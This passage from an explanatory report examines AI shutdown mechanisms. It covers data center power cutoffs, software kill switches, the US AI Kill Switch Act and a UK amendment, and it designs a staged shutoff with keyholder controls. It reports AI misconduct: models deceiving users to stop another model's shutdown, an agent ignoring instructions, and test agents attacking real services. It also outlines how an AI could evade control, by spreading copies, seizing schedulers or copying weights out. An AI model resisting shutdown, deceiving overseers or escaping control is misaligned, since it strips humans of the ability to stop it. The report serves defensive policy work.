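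Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run at many sites that are smaller and harder to spot than the one that produced it. If copies have spread to personal computers or hijacked machines, most of those machines wouldn't be in a room with an EPO, and Barnett and colleagues think that finding them could be effectively impossible.

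The developer can do much more with software, at least for the copies it controls. It can withdraw the model from every site and revoke the credentials its agents use, without sending anyone to a data center. If 19 sites confirm that they have stopped and one doesn't respond, the button at that site becomes useful. This seems the most plausible use of an existing EPO against a widely served model, but somebody must know in advance whom to call.

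### The button, the breakers and a software stop

| | EPO button | Staff opening breakers | Software stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need | Access to the control for each zone | Training, an accurate procedure and access to every breaker | Working credentials and software |
| Time after the decision | A fraction of a second per zone, plus walking | Several minutes per hall | Potentially seconds, at many sites at once |
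| What else stops | Everything in the zone, and its cooling | Whatever else the chosen breakers feed | Little, if the command is precise |
| Work in memory | Lost | Lost | The operator can save it first |
| Reliance on the computers being stopped | None, with a plain wired loop | None, with breakers opened by hand and a paper procedure | High |
| Restart | Someone resets the control and the breakers | Someone closes the breakers | Someone with the right credentials sends a command |

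The times for a software stop are an inference from how such systems work, and they assume that nothing is resisting.

A software stop can work even if the AI ignores instructions. An instruction like the one Yue's agent ignored works only if the model follows it, but the operating system can end the program running the model regardless of what the model outputs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account and also blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios. Such tools fail if the AI has taken over the software that enforces them. Cutting the power still works in that case, which is the main reason to have a power cutoff as well.

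The campaign group ControlAI wants something closer to the middle column. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the switch more as a set of procedures for shutting systems down quickly than as a physical device. A data center that has replaced its EPO with trained staff and a written procedure already has part of this. It would need to add instructions for an emergency with no fire, including who can order a shutdown and how staff can verify that the order is real.

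### Why some people want a physical cut

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Ben Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no internet connection on the power inputs of important equipment, which would trip automatically in an emergency. He objects to proposals that leave the decision to shut down to governments or the industry. An ordinary EPO is mechanically simple, as Rosenfeld wants, but a person still has to decide to use it unless smoke, heat or a gas release triggers it.

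Gruetzemacher gives a more general reason. People don't have to outsmart a very capable system if they can rely on physical limits it can't get around. For example, a server can't run any model without electricity.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can't be relied on to cooperate with a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven AI models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. The models acted to protect the other model, even by deceiving users. The experiment tested what models do when they take part in a shutdown, not whether they can prevent one by force. The result is a good reason not to give an AI system a role in its own off switch. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats reliable off switches as an unsolved problem, partly because some systems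 might act to stop people from using the switches.

### Why others don't want to rely on it

Critics of the idea generally accept that cutting the power stops a computer, but they object that the cut will miss most of the problem or come too late.

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last among six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise. They think cutting power could be useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. They don't expect cutting power to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find the agent and issue an order. In a RAND assessment of last-resort options against an AI spread around the world, Vermeer finds serious limitations even in far more drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that switching off the original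 system may not undo what other people and systems have already done with its output.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that the people in charge would delay a shutdown until a crisis. A shutdown harms identifiable customers, employees and shareholders, while its benefit is a smaller chance of an uncertain disaster for everyone, so each delay looks reasonable. The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then gave in to pressure to reverse the decision. The comparison is weak because nobody was trying to stop a machine. A reader replied that the board lost support because it gave no convincing reason, and that a shutdown with a real reason would hold.

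The OpenAI case is stronger evidence, because the company received an alert about an actual AI system and let it run for seven days before shutting it down. But it is only one case, and the company has since changed its procedure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that delay can make a shutdown more harmful, because turning off an AI system may do enormous damage once power grids, communications or financial markets depend on it.

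These positions are largely compatible. Barnett and colleagues accept that shutting down a system inside known data centers is fairly easy and that shutting down one that has spread may be impossible. The main disagreement is about which situation people will face by the time they decide to act. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because an incident too big for one data center would probably involve many copies or many cooperating systems. If so, a button is useful early, when the evidence of danger is weakest and the decision to press it is hardest to justify.

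Operators can make that early decision easier by reducing the disruption a press would cause. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) observes that a physical cut can affect anything from a single chip to a whole data center, and that broader cuts cause more disruption. It advises finding the least disruptive measure that would end the incident, and knowing who controls it and how to reach them. A company that tests risky agents could run them in a zone that contains nothing else. The duty manager could then cut power to that zone on a suspicion, and a false alarm would interrupt only an experiment.

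## What laws and proposals would add

Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws in 2026 that would require companies to be able to shut down an AI system on a government's order. The US bill covers companies that run large models, while the British proposal also covers data centers. Neither is in force, and an ordinary EPO would not satisfy either.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the incident OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is a draft dated July 13, a week before OpenAI realized that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The details below come from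 that draft, and the introduced version may differ.

The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product built on one, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, a training run that filled the example campus's 50-megawatt building would pass $100 million in about 50 days.

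The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would require these companies to keep the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

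DHS could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which have no minimum harm, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, which includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. Summer Yue's email agent might qualify if its model and the company behind it met the size tests. The order would have to be proportionate, so DHS couldn't justify a full shutdown over deleted emails, but the company would still have to report the incident.

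The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing. In a case like OpenAI's, where agents under test attacked real services, the company could argue that the exclusion applies, and DHS could argue that the attack went beyond the test.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

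Violating the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue from the technology for a company that barely meets the revenue test, but only about 15 percent of it for one earning $50 billion a year.

The reporting deadline is less strict. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and DHS can't order a shutdown over an incident it doesn't know about. If OpenAI's alert on June 27 had counted as awareness, its report would have been due on July 12, eight days after the compromised service failed.

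PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists at least eleven cosponsors for the bill by October 5, most of them Democrats, and no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### A switch made of software

The draft doesn't mention data centers, breakers or electricity, although its title suggests a physical switch. A company could meet all four requirements with software, and would have trouble meeting them any other way because a breaker can't suspend a single account.

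The bill also applies to the company that offers the model, which may not control the EPO if it leases the data hall. A cloud company that sells access to a model could be covered if it earned enough from doing so.

Cutting the power could still matter as a fallback. If a model sabotaged the software meant to stop it, the sabotage would itself be a covered incident, and the company would still have to carry out a shutdown order. A contractual right to have the landlord open the breakers would then be useful, but the draft doesn't require one. A supporter quoted by the Office of Ted Lieu says the bill closes a gap because no current law guarantees that these companies can shut a system down, but the bill would guarantee much less about what happens when the software fails.

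### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a legal power that would apply to the data center itself. His clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), had eleven other sponsors, including two Conservatives. Sobel argued on June 2 that Britain can't now "pull the plug" if an AI system attacks the country or takes over its data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

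It would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that one makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Parliament would have to receive a report within seven days.

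The regulations would also have to require operators of data centers used for AI to have the equipment to carry out a direction, a secure channel for receiving one, and a review process to complete before restarting. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises. Failure to comply would be a crime. The NEC's conditions for letting a staffed site go without a button do not include drills.

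The amendment has a gap similar to the one in the US bill. It applies only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can use the AI system behind the emergency, so it might not cover an agent that escaped from a company's internal tests.

The House of Commons considered the clause with many others on June 16, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It evidently didn't add the clause to the bill, because Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and two other members of the House of Lords proposed a new version there. The new version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 26, closes the gap by covering any AI system operating from a data center. It also adds duties for AI providers and prison terms of up to two years.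 Because of a renumbering mistake, the operator's right to written notice and a court application now refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on enforcement powers.

Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government disagreed, and Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing models elsewhere. The BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), adds that the government's opposition makes the proposal unlikely to become law.

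The government's argument is strong for a model served from many countries. If two of the 20 sites in the earlier example were in Britain, a direction could stop those two, but the other 18 would keep running. The argument is weaker for an agent running in a British data hall and attacking British hospitals. Shutting down that hall would stop the agent there, regardless of what people were developing in other countries.

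In October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a government clause from about the same time would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspectors might find out whether a company's shutdown arrangements work, but inspection powers alone would not give them the authority to use those arrangements. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. Chris Bloore, one of the committee's eleven members, had sponsored Sobel's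 clause.

### What an EPO would contribute

| Requirement | Proposal | What an existing EPO can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model answering users | US | Stop the copies in one zone |
| Suspend one account or pattern of use | US | Nothing |
| Preserve weights and operating records | US | Leave files on disk, but erase records still in memory |
| Shut down a data center | UK | Do it, if staff operate the control for every zone and no other supply remains |
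| Shut down one AI system | UK | Do it only if the system has zones to itself |
| Receive a direction securely | UK | Nothing |
| Hold regular exercises | UK | Take part, though a full test blacks out the zone |
| Complete a review before restarting | UK | Delay the restart, if the reset needs a key |

The British clause leaves the technical requirements to later regulations, so an EPO could become part of a compliant system, though the operator would have to add most of the system's other parts.

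### Stopping a machine and cutting its power

Factories have long had to decide whether an emergency control should cut power at once or stop the machine first. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. It doesn't govern data centers, but its categories fit them well.

| Category | On a machine | In a data center |
|---|---|---|
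| 0 | The control removes power from the motors immediately | The EPO opens the breakers |
| 1 | The control brings the machine to a stop under power, then removes the power | Software saves the work and ends the jobs, then the breakers open |
| 2 | The control brings the machine to a stop and leaves the power on | Software ends the jobs, and the servers stay on |

A heavy spinning part may coast for minutes after its power is cut, whereas a powered brake can stop it in seconds, so a designer would choose category 1 for that machine. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine in a category 2 stop could start moving again if its controls failed. By that standard, the software shutdown that the US bill would accept is a normal stop rather than an emergency stop.

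The standard also distinguishes emergency stopping, which deals with a machine doing something dangerous, from emergency switching off, which deals with danger from the electricity itself. Designers built the EPO for emergency switching off. An AI shutoff would serve as an emergency stop, so it can allow a short delay if the power is certain to go off afterward.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stop functions, also requires that a single human action start the stop and that resetting the control not restart the machine. The reset rule suits an AI shutoff well, but the single-action rule is harder to reconcile with the protection such a shutoff would need against misuse.

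### A second button

In 2001 a network engineer suggested putting a graceful-shutdown button beside the EPO button. Staff who smelled something odd could use it to start an orderly shutdown without crashing every server, and they could still press the EPO button if they saw flames. The graceful shutdown would resemble a category 1 stop if it ended by cutting the power.

The second button would save little work in AI training, because an abrupt cut loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Databases and storage systems would benefit more, because checking them after a crash can take hours, as it did at Backblaze.

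With two buttons side by side, someone could also press the wrong one. A firefighter who pressed the graceful shutdown button by mistake would walk into a room that still had power. The controls would need different colors and shapes, and labels readable through smoke.

### A shutoff for a whole campus

On the example campus, a plain master button linked to every zone would cut 300 megawatts in a fraction of a second, crash every server and leave the grid operator with a sudden surplus. A purpose-built shutoff could work in stages instead:

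1. Staff authorize the stop, which starts a timer and physically disconnects the AI machines from outside networks.
2. The scheduling software saves checkpoints and ends the jobs.
3. After two minutes, the timer opens the breakers zone by zone, including those on second power chains, bypasses and rack batteries.
4. The cooling stops last, and staff lock the breakers open.

The network has to be cut first because two minutes is long enough to copy a model out of the data center. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit link running at full speed could send in 80 seconds.

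Two minutes should also be long enough to save a training checkpoint. For the same model, a checkpoint might take 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes in all, and storage that writes 200 gigabytes a second would save it in 70 seconds. The bytes per weight and the write speed are assumptions, and a site with slower storage would need a longer timer.

The timer must cut power whether or not the software has finished. Some motor drives already do this, removing power after a fixed delay even if the motor has not slowed down. If the AI system had taken over the scheduler, it could keep the scheduler from saving or ending anything, but the breakers would still open. It could also spend the two minutes damaging stored data, so staff would need a way to cut power immediately.

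If the timer opened one zone every three seconds, all 96 would be off in just under five minutes. Power use would fall by about a megawatt a second, which is much easier for the grid to absorb. The whole sequence would take less than seven minutes, compared with 25 minutes for four people pressing 24 buttons each at the walking pace assumed earlier.

The fire button would have to stay separate. A crew facing a burning rack can't wait for a timer or find a second keyholder.

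### Who could use it, and who could undo it

Requiring two people to authorize the stop would prevent one confused or angry employee from blacking out the campus. It would also make the stop harder to use in a real emergency, because both people would have to be available. Adding a third keyholder would help, because any two of the three could then authorize the stop. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that staff can reach each keyholder in time in 90 percent of cases and that each keyholder would wrongly approve 1 in 20 forged orders.

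| Keys needed | Enough keyholders reached in time | Forged orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 90% | 1 in 20 |
| Both of two people's | 81% | 1 in 400 |
| Any two of three people's | 97% | About 1 in 140 |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree works better than relying on one person on both counts. But the calculation treats the keyholders' judgments as independent, and they may not be. All three might read the same forged message, or the same false logs from the AI system.

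Restarting needs similar protection. The British clause would require a review and measures to prevent a repeat before a data center resumed work. The US draft contains no such step, and a challenge is the only way it sets out for an order to end. In factories, each worker puts a padlock on the open breaker, and nobody can close it until all of them have removed their locks. An operator and a regulator could share control of a restart in the same way.

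### Another way to cause an outage

Every added switch can be triggered by mistake. Suppose each of the campus's 96 zone buttons is activated unintentionally once in 50 years, the rate assumed earlier for a room. A master control with the same rate would cut 96 times as much power each time, so over the long run it would cause as much lost computing as all the zone buttons together, doubling the total. If two-person control reduced its rate to once in 1,000 years, the master control would add only 5 percent to the loss from the zone buttons.

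An average doesn't show the worst case, though. The master control blacks out the whole campus every time it is used, which the zone buttons almost never do. If a hospital had its backup in another hall, its systems would keep running after a mistaken zone press but not after a mistaken site shutdown. Confining the master control to zones that run only AI would limit the damage.

A control that responds to outside orders also attracts attackers. According to Westminster Brief, one member in the debate that included Sobel's clause warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Anyone who could forge a minister's direction might be able to shut down a data center.

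The best protection against forgery is for the secure channel to carry a message to staff, not a signal to the breakers. Staff could then call back on a known number before acting. The call would add a few minutes, and an AI system that can imitate voices could attack it. But a forged message would still have to deceive staff, whereas a forged signal would work if a relay accepted it.

### Which safeguards have a record

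Machine builders have used category 1 stops for decades. In ordinary server rooms, UPS software commonly shuts servers down in sequence before the batteries run out, and AI companies routinely stop training jobs at a checkpoint. These methods have all worked many times, but on equipment that wasn't resisting shutdown.

Two-person control also has a long history, notably in handling nuclear weapons. Military crews train for it constantly and work under strict discipline, so their results may not apply to a rented data hall with a small night shift. Padlocks on breakers are routine in industrial maintenance.

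No published test combines these measures to stop an AI system that is trying to keep running. An operator could approximate such a test by letting security testers control the scheduler during a drill and try to prevent the shutdown. The drill would succeed if the network links disconnected and the breakers opened on time despite the testers' efforts.

Drills would interrupt less computing than operators might fear. If the example campus tested one zone a week for four hours, it would cover all 96 in less than two years and lose the equivalent of four hours of the whole campus's computing. But testing zones separately would miss a fault in the link that connects them, such as the extra loop at Trinity.
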